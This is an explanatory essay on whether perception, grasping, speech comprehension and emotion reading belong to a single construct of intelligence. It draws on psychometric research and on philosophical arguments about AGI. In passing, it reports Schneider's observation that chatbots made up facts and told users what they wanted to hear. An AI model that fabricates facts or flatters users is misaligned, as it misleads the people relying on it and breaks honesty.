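# Do visual perception, grasping, speech and reading emotional cues belong to one construct of intelligence?

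## What does it mean to ask whether these abilities form one construct?

People attribute intelligence to humans, some other animals and now machines, based on what each can do. Psychologists have disputed for more than a century whether intelligence is one ability or several. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face the same question because they have tried to build very different capacities, including visual perception, grasping (skilled use of the hands), speech comprehension and the reading of emotional cues.

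When someone at a table asks for a cup, the person at the sink has to understand the spoken request, recognise the cup among the other dishes, grasp it without dropping it, and perhaps notice from the voice that the speaker is upset. Each step seems to take intelligence, but it is unclear whether they all draw on a single underlying ability. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) hold that any construct uniting such capacities would be artificial, and that theorists could assemble it in different ways. Testing that view requires clarifying what a construct is and what it would take for four abilities to belong to one.

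### Constructs, correlations and factors

A construct is a property that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from patterns in what they can observe. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, give anxiety and self-esteem as examples from psychology, and energy and the chemical bond as examples from physics and chemistry. A clinician, for instance, infers anxiety from a patient's reports of worried thoughts and a racing pulse. If the two never occurred together, she would have little reason to treat them as signs of one construct.

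The most important pattern for mental abilities is correlation. A correlation coefficient, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across a group. It ranges from −1 (a perfect negative relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect positive relation). If vocabulary and puzzle-solving correlate at 0.5, people with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at puzzles, with many exceptions. Squaring r gives the share of variance (the spread in people's scores) that the two tests have in common, which is a quarter in this example.

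The following table gives invented correlations between four tests taken by the same large group of people.

| | Vocabulary | Pattern puzzles | Digit memory | Telling tones apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.56 | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Digit memory | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.30 |
| Telling tones apart | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – |

Every entry is positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. Real batteries of mental tests show it too, and Gignac and Szodorai estimate their average correlation at about 0.45 to 0.50.

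Factor analysis describes many correlated scores by a few underlying variables, called factors. In its simplest form, it treats a person's score on a test as their level on a general factor multiplied by the test's loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. The loading measures how strongly the test is related to the factor. When all scores are on a standard scale and the remainders are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for puzzles, 0.6 for digit memory and 0.5 for tones reproduce the whole table. For example, the correlation between vocabulary and puzzles is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Real data never fit so exactly. The general factor that researchers extract this way from a varied set of mental tests is called g.

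Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that g accounts for. In the example the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent, which average 43.5 per cent.

That average can be high even when one of the abilities has no part in g. If a test of grasping replaced the tone test and correlated at zero with the other three, its loading on g would be zero. Yet the average share would fall only to about 37 per cent, which is still respectable for a human battery. A large general factor in a battery is therefore poor evidence that any particular ability belongs to it, and one has to look at that ability's own loading.

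### From Spearman to the CHC hierarchy

Charles Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) reported the original evidence for general intelligence, which included tests of perception. At a village school in England, he tested how well the 24 oldest children could tell apart musical pitches, shades and weights, and compared the results with three people's rankings of the children's cleverness and common sense. All nine correlations were positive, with a minimum of 0.25 and an average of 0.38. At a preparatory school for boys, marks in classics correlated at 0.83 with marks in French, 0.70 with marks in mathematics and 0.66 with the ability to tell two pitches apart. Musical talent correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with pitch discrimination (0.40), which is odd if music depends on a separate faculty of the ear. Spearman concluded that all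 branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", which leaves open whether they share one function or several, the subject of most of the debate since.

His exact figures are less trustworthy than his general result. He raised his correlations to correct for measurement error, and for some of the sensory tests he had to guess how large that error was. After correction, general intelligence correlated at 0.94 with pitch discrimination, 0.57 with light discrimination and 0.44 with weight discrimination. The pitch figure came from 22 boys at the preparatory school who were taking music lessons. For the 24 village children, whom he labelled "the uncultured", he gave 0.72. One of his calculations for the village school produced a correlation of 1.01, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1.

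The finding that the correlations are positive has held up much better. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how the psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 sets of test data from the twentieth century, including data from researchers who had reported no general factor. Carroll found positive correlations throughout, and in every set he found a general component that accounted for around 40 per cent of the differences in performance, sometimes more. The usual range is about 40 to 50 per cent, though Gignac and Szodorai put the lower end at 35. This general component, g, therefore usually leaves at least half of the variation in scores unexplained.

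Deary and colleagues report that when a large group of people takes two different and varied sets of cognitive tests, the g from one set correlates highly with the g from the other, so the ranking of individuals depends little on which set is used. This is a real problem for the view that g merely reflects the tester's choice of tests. But the finding comes from cognitive tests, and we can't assume it would hold if half the tests measured dexterity and the reading of faces.

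A single general factor, g, cannot fully explain how test scores correlate. Two memory tests, for example, usually correlate more closely with each other than either does with a vocabulary test. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model accounts for this by arranging abilities in three levels. Narrow abilities, such as reading comprehension or telling speech sounds apart, are at the bottom. Those that correlate strongly form broad abilities at the middle level, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), working memory and visual processing. In most versions, g is at the top. Gignac and Szodorai cite a review that lists 17 broad abilities, with typical correlations between them of 0.60 to 0.65.

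The four capacities fit this scheme unevenly. Visual perception has a broad ability of its own. Speech comprehension falls under two, since hearing the sounds belongs to auditory processing and understanding the words belongs to acquired knowledge of language. Grasping comes closest to psychomotor ability, which is also on the list. For emotion, *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) mentions a recent proposal to add a broad domain of emotional intelligence. An ability's inclusion in the taxonomy is not evidence that it loads highly on g, and the taxonomy also includes the sense of smell.

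Cattell, Horn and Carroll also disagreed about the top of the hierarchy. McGrew recounts that a colleague brokered the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons, and that both Horn and Carroll were unhappy when readers took it for a shared theory. Horn regarded g as a statistical abstraction that corresponds to no ability in the brain. Carroll thought g might well reflect something biological, though he conceded in print that it might be a mathematical artefact. Cattell preferred several general capacities, including reasoning, memory and speed, and put the senses and movement in a separate group of "provincial powers", which would include seeing and grasping.

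### Four claims that need separate evidence

To say that visual perception, grasping, speech comprehension and reading emotional cues form one construct may mean any of four things.

- The correlation claim: individuals who do well at one of them tend to do well at the others.
- The mechanism claim: the abilities depend on some shared process or resource.
- The definition claim: one reasonable definition of intelligence covers them all.
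- The score claim: someone can add them into a single number that means something.

Writers on intelligence often slide from one of these to another, and evidence for one need not support the rest.

Whether abilities correlate is a different question from whether they share a mechanism. McGrew separates psychometric g, the statistical factor, from theoretical g, the still unidentified mechanism in the brain that might produce it. The factor describes differences between people, so nobody could find it by studying one person. For this reason the psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, denied that it is a psychological process. Digit span correlates with other abilities across a population, but raising it in one person can leave those other abilities unchanged. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who practised remembering digits for about 250 hours and reached spans of 68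 and 82, where a typical adult manages about seven. Other researchers found that training people on digits did not even improve their memory for letters.

This does not refute a shared mechanism, since practice may teach a trick that bypasses it. Another study that Gignac and Szodorai describe gives some evidence for a shared mechanism. In it, 101 people took nine tests of memory and speed on 100 occasions. Each person's scores on the different tests tended to rise and fall together from day to day, though the tests correlated more weakly within a person than across people. But a common cause is only one possible source of such patterns. In *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023) present network models as an alternative, in which abilities are linked directly to one another and no general factor underlies them.

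Abilities can also share a mechanism without being correlated. In a batch of phones with identical processors, the camera software and the speech software both depend on the processor. Because the processor does not vary within the batch, it produces no correlation between how well the two programs perform.

Correlations also depend on the group being measured. Among some younger children at the village school, Spearman found that finer pitch discrimination went with lower intellectual grades (r = −0.25). After he corrected for measurement error and the children's ages, the correlation was +0.41. The group was too small for either number to be strong evidence, but the reversal shows how much the mix of individuals can affect the result. A positive manifold among people is therefore not evidence of one among AI systems, and researchers have to test for that separately.

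A correlation with intelligence test scores is not enough to make something part of intelligence. Deary and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.8 between intelligence scores at about age 11 and national examination results at 16. Gignac and Szodorai nevertheless treat academic achievement as a different construct, because examination candidates have studied the material and they define intelligence as the capacity to reach novel goals. Childhood test scores also correlate with lifespan, at about 0.15 to 0.2, but nobody counts longevity as part of intelligence. Correlation may not be necessary either. If intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest, then all four capacities plausibly qualify whether or not they correlate with each other. If the goals must be novel, as Gignac and Szodorai require, picking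 up a familiar cup for the thousandth time would not qualify, while working out how to lift an unfamiliar object might.

As for the score claim, a total of the four scores means something only if there is a reason for adding them with the chosen weights, and a correlation does not supply one. Even when two abilities correlate at 0.5, many people are good at one and poor at the other, so someone must decide how far the strength makes up for the weakness. The abilities do not strictly need a shared cause. Decathlon points rank athletes usefully, although the events call on different strengths, because people agree on what the total is for. Some constructs are made up of their components in this way, while others are supposed to cause the scores that measure them.

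Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with broad abilities, usually defined by comparison with humans. Because "general" must refer to some set of abilities, any definition of AGI rests on assumptions, stated or not, about which capacities belong to intelligence and how they combine. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, a critic quotes a group of authors who argue that AGI has arrived and that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence". If they are right, a system that cannot grasp objects can qualify as AGI. But if grasping belongs to the construct and other strengths cannot compensate for lacking it, the same system does not qualify, however well it reasons.

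## Why do some philosophers say general intelligence is an artificial composite?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against what they call the linear model of intelligence, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more. The usual story of AI progress depends on such a scale, with narrow AI below humans, AGI level with them and superintelligence above. Talk of intelligence growing exponentially depends on it too, since an exponential curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis. The view that language models have already reached the human level also seems to depend on it. The philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks defend that view with two colleagues, according to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026).

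### The argument from the four capacities

The core of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is a single paragraph, which comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Visual perception, five-finger grasping, speech comprehension and responding to emotional cues all require intelligence.
2. It is not clear that these capacities belong in one construct with abilities such as solving verbal puzzles.
3. A concept of general intelligence that leaves them out misses a large part of human cognition, and of what AI researchers have worked on.
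4. If the concept includes them, theorists can piece it together in different ways and give its parts different weights.
5. Any construct that unites them is therefore an invention of theorists, and nothing robustly unified in the world corresponds to it.

Both narrow and wide constructs of general intelligence have problems. A narrow construct, built from the puzzles in intelligence tests, may be coherent but leaves out too much. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, yet Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it would be plainly wrong to conclude from this that they can respond flexibly to a wide range of real situations. A wide construct covers enough, but someone has to decide what to include and how much weight to give each part.

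To show how many decisions that takes, they imagine building a score. A theorist sorts cognitive work into types of task, gives each type a weight, measures a system on every type and combines the results into one number. The combining rule might be nonlinear, so that serious incompetence at something important lowers the total however well the system does elsewhere. If the system gets 3.56 on this Model X, they say, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They assert this without constructing either model, and how different the results would be depends on the scores and weights involved.

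A mathematical result gives these philosophers some support, although they don't use it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Chollet (2019) discusses the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that any two optimisation algorithms do equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible problem. Systems can therefore be ranked only by counting some problems more than others. As Chollet points out, the problems that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. But weighting problems by how often they occur could still produce different rankings for a bat and a surgeon, because they meet very different problems.

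The step to the conclusion is weaker. The capacities could belong together even if it is unclear whether they do, and even if we are free to choose how to weight them. For example, a tailor and a shoemaker measuring body size would give height, arm length and foot length different weights, and neither set is the correct one. The measurements are still correlated, because the same process of growth affects them all, so most sensible weightings would put people in a similar order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they write that a single scale throws away a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". Their argument therefore works only if the correlations are weak, which is an empirical matter.

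### Evidence from people, animals and machines

Their argument about humans relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several distinct intelligences rather than one general ability. His list later grew to eight. Visual perception fits best under spatial intelligence, grasping under bodily-kinaesthetic, speech comprehension under linguistic, and reading emotional cues under interpersonal. If Gardner is right, the four capacities do not belong to one construct.

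Gardner used eight criteria to decide what counts as an intelligence, including whether brain damage can remove the ability while sparing others, whether it develops on its own course, and whether prodigies and savants have it to an exceptional degree. Only one of the eight concerns results from mental tests. Most of the others concern mechanisms and development, and such evidence can't show that abilities are uncorrelated. For example, arms are separable because someone can lose one and keep the other, but people with a strong left arm usually have a strong right arm too.

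Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Gardner for "poor correlations among different types of intellectual skills", but this claim is contested. Gignac and Szodorai report correlations between mental tests, and between broad abilities, that are not poor by the standards of psychology. These correlations come mostly from cognitive tests, so they are stronger evidence against Gardner on spatial and linguistic ability than on dexterity or emotion, where his theory needs to be tested directly.

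Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that even if Gardner is wrong, IQ tests at best correlate with one kind of cognitive capacity "in one species", and nothing follows about other kinds of mind. Gignac and Szodorai report general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans too, but each factor describes differences among animals of one species and doesn't put a dog and an orangutan on the same scale.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made comparisons between species central to an earlier attack on the idea of intelligence as a single dimension, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, in The Technium. Kelly asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence of such an order. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. A New Atlantis post on Kelly's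 essay gives an example closer to the four capacities, saying that dogs respond to people's tone of voice and facial expressions in ways that chimpanzees cannot, while crows use tools and dogs don't. A species can therefore be skilled with emotional cues but not with objects, even if the two skills go together among people.

Kelly goes too far in concluding that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post written in reply, compares intelligence to playing centre field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is better at the position than the post's author because they are better at all of these skills. This is a case of dominance, in which one party scores at least as high as the other on every ability and higher on at least one. Model X and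 Model Y will then give the same ranking as long as both give every ability a positive weight, although the size of the gap may differ.

One reader of the post objected that people know the component skills of a centre fielder much better than those of intelligence. The choice of skills matters because a longer list makes dominance rarer. A human might dominate a bat on a list of puzzles, but not once the list includes echolocation. Kelly also expects no dominance on empirical grounds, because engineers can't optimise everything at once and specialised systems will beat a mind that does everything. If he is right, no single machine will do everything better than people, but this forecast doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions.

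The philosopher Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls the AI systems built so far savant systems because they far exceed humans at some things and have serious deficits at others. Her examples are chatbots that could write ten pages in seconds but also made up facts and told users what they wanted to hear. She does not expect AI to pass through "strict AGI", meaning behaviour indistinguishable from a normal human's on cognitive tasks, because designers would have to remove strengths that the systems already have. She thinks a savant system could become superintelligent without ever having resembled a human.

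Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that intelligence is like a mountain with a well-defined summit and a three-quarter mark that hikers pass whichever path they take. If it were, a savant system might at some point reach a human level overall without having a human mix of abilities, and intelligence could still be measured on a linear scale. The uneven abilities of chatbots can't establish their claim alone, because people also have strengths and weaknesses, yet their scores on different abilities correlate.

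They also blame the linear model for the habit of judging a system's general level by one absurd mistake. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, they say, has a blind spot, much as humans do with optical illusions, and the error doesn't reveal its general level. This is sound advice, but someone who believes in a single scale can give it too. Clever people sometimes fail easy items on intelligence tests, which is why testers use many items.

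Schneider's own account of general intelligence describes a kind of unity that the composite argument doesn't undermine. She says a being has general intelligence if it integrates information across senses and subjects and responds flexibly to new situations. Dogs and octopuses do this, and she thinks chatbots that handle text, images and voice do too. Someone fetching a cup for an upset friend combines what they hear, see and feel in a single action. Whether a system combines information like this depends on how it works, not on the weights chosen for a composite score. But showing that it does wouldn't give us a measure of its intelligence, and the evidence has to come from studying its mechanisms.

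### Skills and the ability to acquire them

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say little to defend the assumption that seeing and grasping require intelligence. For vision, their reason is that attempts to reproduce it in computers have shown how complex the processing is. But complexity can't be enough to make a process intelligent, since the human immune system is extremely complex and few people would call it intelligent.

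Chollet would object more fundamentally that skill is the output of intelligence, and that doing an ordinary task well never proves a system intelligent. People infer intelligence from chess skill because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general capacity to learn it. A chess program, however, may owe its strength to its programmers or to an enormous amount of practice. Chollet describes a program that stores situations with good responses, and responds to each new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game. A robot hand that worked this way might grip cups perfectly and still have almost no intelligence by his standard.

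Chilson and Schwitzgebel also complain that the human standard shifts, because people regarded chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it. Chollet thinks the critics who stopped regarding chess that way had correctly noticed that the intelligence was in the researchers who wrote the program, and that the program was only its product.

He defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skills over some range of tasks, which he calls its scope. Roughly, each task contributes

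value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average contribution across the scope. Priors are the share of the solution that the system has before training starts. Experience is the relevant new information it takes in during training, on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the final solution differs from the simplest program that would have handled the training cases perfectly. Chollet expresses all three through the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. No general procedure can compute those lengths, so the formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests than as a working instrument.

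In an example with invented numbers, two robot hands end up equally good at lifting unfamiliar objects. The task has a difficulty of 0.6, and each hand starts with priors of 0.2. If one needs experience of 0.4, its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1. If the other needs 1.0, its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5, half as high for the same skill.

Seeing, grasping and speech could be different products of one ability to learn, but showing this would require evidence that quick learners in one domain are also quick learners in the others. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts Chollet's definition and concludes that a more intelligent system is also more generally intelligent, because it can apply its intelligence to a broader range of skills. That follows only if greater efficiency spreads across tasks. A system might become very quick at learning manual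 skills and stay slow at learning to follow speech, and its average would still go up. The formula gives a number whether or not the two kinds of learning have anything in common.

The "value" in the formula is also a weight that someone assigns to each task, and Chollet writes that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". To assess human-like intelligence, he would give high values to tasks that matter to humans and zero to those that don't. Model X and Model Y would then correspond to two sets of values.

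Chollet accepts this. He argues that a human frame of reference is legitimate and even necessary, because human tasks are the only scope that researchers can meaningfully assess for now. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why the standard should be humans rather than apes, who presumably have general intelligence too. Both sides agree that human intelligence is specialised. Chollet's best example is that people can find the shortest route through a small number of points almost perfectly by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. The two sides still disagree about whether choosing the human scope deliberately makes the choice acceptable. For a stated purpose it often does, but different purposes call for different composites, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect.

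Which of the four capacities a test of general intelligence measures depends largely on the choice of tasks. Chollet's formal definition could apply to a robot learning to grasp, since its inputs can be sensor readings and its outputs movements. But the benchmark he proposed alongside it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on grids. He excludes language to keep out acquired knowledge, and he sets aside inborn reflexes, including the infant's grasp reflex, as too specific to be of interest except to someone building an artificial human body. ARC therefore tests no grasping, speech or response to emotion, and at most a limited form of visual perception.

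Gignac and Szodorai consider Chollet's definition too narrow, because learning efficiency is only one of the broad abilities in the CHC model. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet written as a dialogue, similarly treats skill-acquisition efficiency as a manifestation of intelligence, but probably not all that people ordinarily mean by the word. Gignac and Szodorai instead define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal, which humans do through perceptual and cognitive processes and AI systems do through computational algorithms. On this definition, seeing and hearing are among the processes through which humans exercise intelligence, even if a practised skill does not itself demonstrate it.

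In practice they require standardised tests with widely agreed answers, which suit some of the four capacities better than others. A tester can check whether a hand lifts an object or drops it, whether a listener understands a sentence, and whether someone names the emotion that an actor was trying to express. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel's fourth capacity includes responding to emotional cues as well as reading them, and there is much less agreement on the right way to respond to a friend in distress.

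Another difficulty is that whether a task is new depends on who is taking the test. Gripping a spoon is new to an infant but routine for an adult. A language model may have been trained on many similar exam questions, and Gignac and Szodorai would then call a high score achievement rather than intelligence. The same test can therefore measure intelligence in one test-taker and something else in another. To compare a person with a machine, a tester has to find tasks that are new to both and decide how many of them should involve hands, voices or faces.

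Unlike Chollet, Gignac and Szodorai have a reply to the weighting problem. They define AGI as the shared variance in AI systems' performance across a diverse range of tasks and modalities, so the weights would come from correlations in the data rather than from anyone's sense of what matters. If tests of all four capacities loaded strongly on one factor, that would be a good answer to Model Y. But someone still has to select the tests, and the method yields nothing useful about grasping if grasping is uncorrelated with the rest.

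Chilson and Schwitzgebel count both practised skill and the ability to learn as intelligence, and say that success needn't come at the first attempt. They think skill and learning ability are so different that any weighting of one against the other is arbitrary. A theorist who separates them has one more weight to choose.

### A definition that does not supply a scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. All four capacities fit this definition, so in one sense the two philosophers accept that they belong together. But a broad definition can group capacities together without providing a scale. Health, for example, covers eyesight, breathing and the joints, and doctors can say what these have in common, but there is no obvious answer to whether a person with asthma is healthier than a person with arthritis.

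The definition supports some comparisons. They say that a system's intelligence is more general the broader the range of goals and environments in which it can succeed. If one system can do everything another can and more, its range is broader however the goals and environments are weighted. Other comparisons require counting goals, and it isn't clear how to do that. For example, picking up a cup and picking up a pen might be two goals or one. For such reasons they call intelligence "massively multidimensional" and would abandon the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

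Yet they also concede that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Plausible ways of scoring therefore sometimes give the same order, even when the higher-ranked system is not better at everything, as humans are not at chess. This makes their case against exact scores such as 3.56 much stronger than any case against ranking in general.

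A definition this broad covers very different things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that even the simplest entity that uses information to achieve goals can succeed in some environments, which arguably gives a thermostat a little intelligence. Chollet observes that markets, companies and biological evolution also fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, and he thinks the only reason people don't call them intelligent is that they aren't human-like enough. Visual perception and grasping may therefore both meet the definition while having no more in common with each other than either has with a market.

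Calling a composite "artificial" can also mean either that people chose its components or that nothing in the world corresponds to it. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, which a tester could measure with sprints, marathons, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws. He expects that all the results would correlate and yield a general factor. No single organ would correspond to that factor, experts would argue about which events to include, and a very fit person would still be helpless in most of the universe. The total would be artificial because people chose the events, but it would also reflect a real tendency for physical abilities to go together. If the four capacities are related in the same way, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that someone has to choose the weights but wrong that nothing in the world corresponds to the construct.

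## Do people who see well or follow speech well also reason well?

Chollet's comparison with physical fitness applies to the four capacities only if people who are good at one also tend to be good at the others and at reasoning. Researchers have tested this for vision and speech in thousands of people.

In the CHC model, visual processing ability correlates with the other broad abilities, but this doesn't establish that people who see well also reason well, because many of the tests behind that ability require reasoning about shapes. Walker, Palermo and Gignac (2025), in *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication*, measured it with the paper folding test, in which people see drawings of a sheet of paper being folded and then punched with a hole, and choose the picture that shows the sheet unfolded. Anyone who can make out the drawings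 sees well enough to take the test, so scores reveal little about differences in seeing. Measuring those differences requires tests that are difficult because of what people have to see.

### Basic visual tasks

People talk about having good eyes as if one quality made a person better at every visual task. There is a physiological reason to expect tests of basic vision to correlate with one another. For example, someone with fewer light-sensitive cells in the retina should do worse on any task that requires fine detail.

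Scores on different vision tests correlate only weakly. Cappe and colleagues gave 40 people six tests, including visual acuity, contrast detection (seeing a very faint pattern) and vernier discrimination (judging whether two lines are exactly aligned). People scored consistently when they repeated a test, but the correlations between different tests were weak. A later study with 19 tests found much the same in young and older adults, according to *Examining the relationship between ssVEP and psychophysical measures of contrast sensitivity* (Morea, Garobbio and colleagues, 2026).

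The consistency matters because random error in a test lowers its correlation with everything else. A test's reliability is roughly the correlation between two sets of results from the same people. In theory,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B),

and dividing the observed correlation by the square root gives an estimate of the true one. If both tests have a reliability of 0.8, a correlation of 0.2 rises only to 0.25. When tests are reliable, then, random error can't be hiding a strong common factor.

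The correction makes more difference to Morea and colleagues' new results. They showed 35 healthy young adults a patch of stripes and measured the faintest stripes, the finest stripes and the smallest tilt each person could see. The tests of contrast and tilt correlated at 0.45, with reliabilities of 0.63 and 0.74. The estimated true correlation is 0.45 ÷ √(0.63 × 0.74), or about 0.66. The other two correlations, 0.36 and 0.40, rise to nearly 0.5. Even before correction, the correlations are only a little below the average correlation between mental tests.

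This is weak evidence for a common factor. With 35 people, an observed correlation of 0.45 is compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 0.7 in the wider population. The three tests also used the same striped pattern, which may have made them more alike than most visual tests. Part of the correlation may also come from concentration rather than vision, since people who concentrate well do better on any long series of difficult judgements.

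To remove that influence, Morea and colleagues also measured vision without asking for any judgements. Participants watched flickering stripes while scalp electrodes recorded the brain's response, and the researchers took the point where the response faded into background noise as the limit of the person's vision. The correlations fell to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.06, and none was statistically significant. They should have risen if lapses of attention had been hiding a common visual factor.

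This might mean that concentration produced much of the correlation between the ordinary tests. However, the electrical measures barely correlated with the ordinary measures of the same abilities either (0.17 for contrast, 0.17 for fine detail and −0.04 for tilt). The two methods may measure different things, partly because flicker engages other pathways in the visual system. If so, the electrical results do little to explain why the ordinary tests correlate.

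Other studies suggest that basic visual skills form small clusters. Among roughly a hundred adults in *Why is the processing of global motion impaired* (2016), two tests of seeing the overall direction of moving elements correlated at 0.58 with each other. They correlated at only 0.16 to 0.29 with two tests of seeing static or briefly appearing shapes. Contrast detection also involves more than one skill. Morea and colleagues note that people's thresholds correlate strongly for stripes of similar width but hardly at all between broad and fine stripes.

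Searching for a target among distractors involves more than basic vision, but people's performance is no more consistent across tasks. *Stable individual differences in strategies within, but not between, visual search tasks* (2020) reports an average correlation of only 0.2 between people's reaction times on three search tasks. In *No common factor for illusory percepts*, Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023) tested 82 young adults and found that responses to different ambiguous figures were correlated with each other but unrelated to a tendency to see faces or animals in clouds and tree trunks. Being prone to illusions isn't a skill, so this result is weaker evidence about ability than the search result.

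### Recognising objects

Object recognition is closer to a single ability than basic vision is. The psychologist Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues have found that people who are good at telling apart similar objects of one kind tend to be good with other kinds too. They call this general ability *o*.

Researchers usually measure object recognition with computer-generated objects that nobody has seen before, so that birdwatchers and car enthusiasts have no advantage. In one task, a figure called a Greeble appears for a second or less, and the participant then picks it out from three similar ones, sometimes seen from a different angle. In another, participants study six objects called Ziggerins for 20 seconds and later try to recognise them among unfamiliar ones.

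Two such tests typically correlate at only 0.3 to 0.4, because each has its own format and objects. *Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images* (2023) explains that researchers combine tests because these peculiarities then partly cancel out. A total from just two tests correlates at about 0.8 with a factor based on six. Tests that correlate only modestly with each other can therefore still reflect a fairly general ability, provided that they all have something in common. The 19 basic visual tests apparently had much less in common.

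Object recognition ability (*o*) extends beyond novel objects. Gronau, Smithson and Gauthier (2026), in *Object recognition ability predicts episodic location memory, enhanced by meaningfulness*, cite evidence that *o* measured with familiar objects such as birds and planes correlates perfectly with *o* measured with novel ones, once measurement error is removed. *Match me if you can* (2022) found that people who were better at comparing faces, fingerprints, firearms or artificial prints tended to be better at comparing the others too. Skill at these comparisons was mostly unrelated to skill at visual search.

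Some recognition skills are nevertheless specific to one kind of object. Smithson, Lin and Gauthier (2026), in *Using scene proximity judgments to study food-specific recognition ability*, gave 204 adults two tests of telling similar dishes apart. Scores on the two tests still correlated after the researchers controlled for *o* and for the ability to recognise city scenes. People who avoid unfamiliar food did worse, possibly because they have seen fewer dishes.

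Gronau and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between *o* and general intelligence (g) in 154 adults, who took eight object recognition tasks and three tests of g covering pattern puzzles, number series and vocabulary. The two total scores had reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.87, so the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.63 ÷ √(0.90 × 0.87), or about 0.71. Researchers used to think that *o* had little to do with intelligence. *Individual differences in perceptual abilities in medical imaging* (2017), a paper on reading chest X-rays, cites earlier evidence that a test of recognising novel objects measured something independent of general intelligence.

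Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so *o* and g would share about half of their reliable variance. This may overestimate the overlap for object recognition in general, because the original battery was designed to show that *o* could be measured with tasks that also drew on general intelligence. The memory demands of some tasks don't explain the overlap, since the four tasks that mainly tested perception correlated more strongly with g (0.58) than the four that relied on memory (0.48).

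The half of *o* that is not shared with g also helps predict visual performance. Gronau and colleagues asked the same people to remember where 288 pictures had appeared on a screen. *o* explained 9 per cent of the differences in performance beyond what age, gender, g, working memory and basic visual discrimination explained. Testing only a person's reasoning would therefore miss information that helps predict how well they would do at a visual job.

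### Recognising faces

Face recognition has seemed to be the great exception to the positive manifold, the tendency of mental abilities to correlate positively. In the Cambridge Face Memory Test, people study six unfamiliar faces and then pick them out from sets of three. Yovel, Wilmer and Duchaine (2014), in *What can individual differences reveal about face processing?*, put the average correlation between face recognition and general intelligence at 0.01. If that were right, reasoning ability would not predict how well people remember faces.

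Face memory has little in common even with other kinds of memory. Wilmer, Germine and Nakayama (2014), in *Face recognition*, report that face memory scores share 3 per cent of their variance with scores for recognising pairs of words (3,003 people) and 7 per cent with scores for recognising abstract art (4,475 people).

The Cambridge test is reasonably good, so poor measurement doesn't explain the correlations near zero. Its scores correlate at 0.60 with a test of ranking faces by similarity and at 0.52 with a test of naming celebrities. Yovel and colleagues also report that identical twins' scores correlate at 0.70, which would be very unlikely if the scores were mostly noise.

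Earlier psychologists mistook an ability's independence from other abilities for bad measurement. Wilmer and colleagues describe a social intelligence test from the late 1920s that included a section on recognising faces. Its sections correlated weakly with one another, the face section most weakly, and critics rejected the whole test as invalid. In 1997 the Wechsler Memory Scale, a widely used set of memory tests, added a face section. Researchers complained that it didn't correlate with the other measures, and the next edition left it out.

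If designers throw out tests because they don't correlate with the rest, the remaining tests will correlate more strongly than human abilities do in general. These two cases don't show how often designers did this, and Carroll's 400 data sets make it unlikely that the whole positive manifold arose this way. But the two cases support Chilson and Schwitzgebel's suspicion that a general factor depends partly on what people decided to test.

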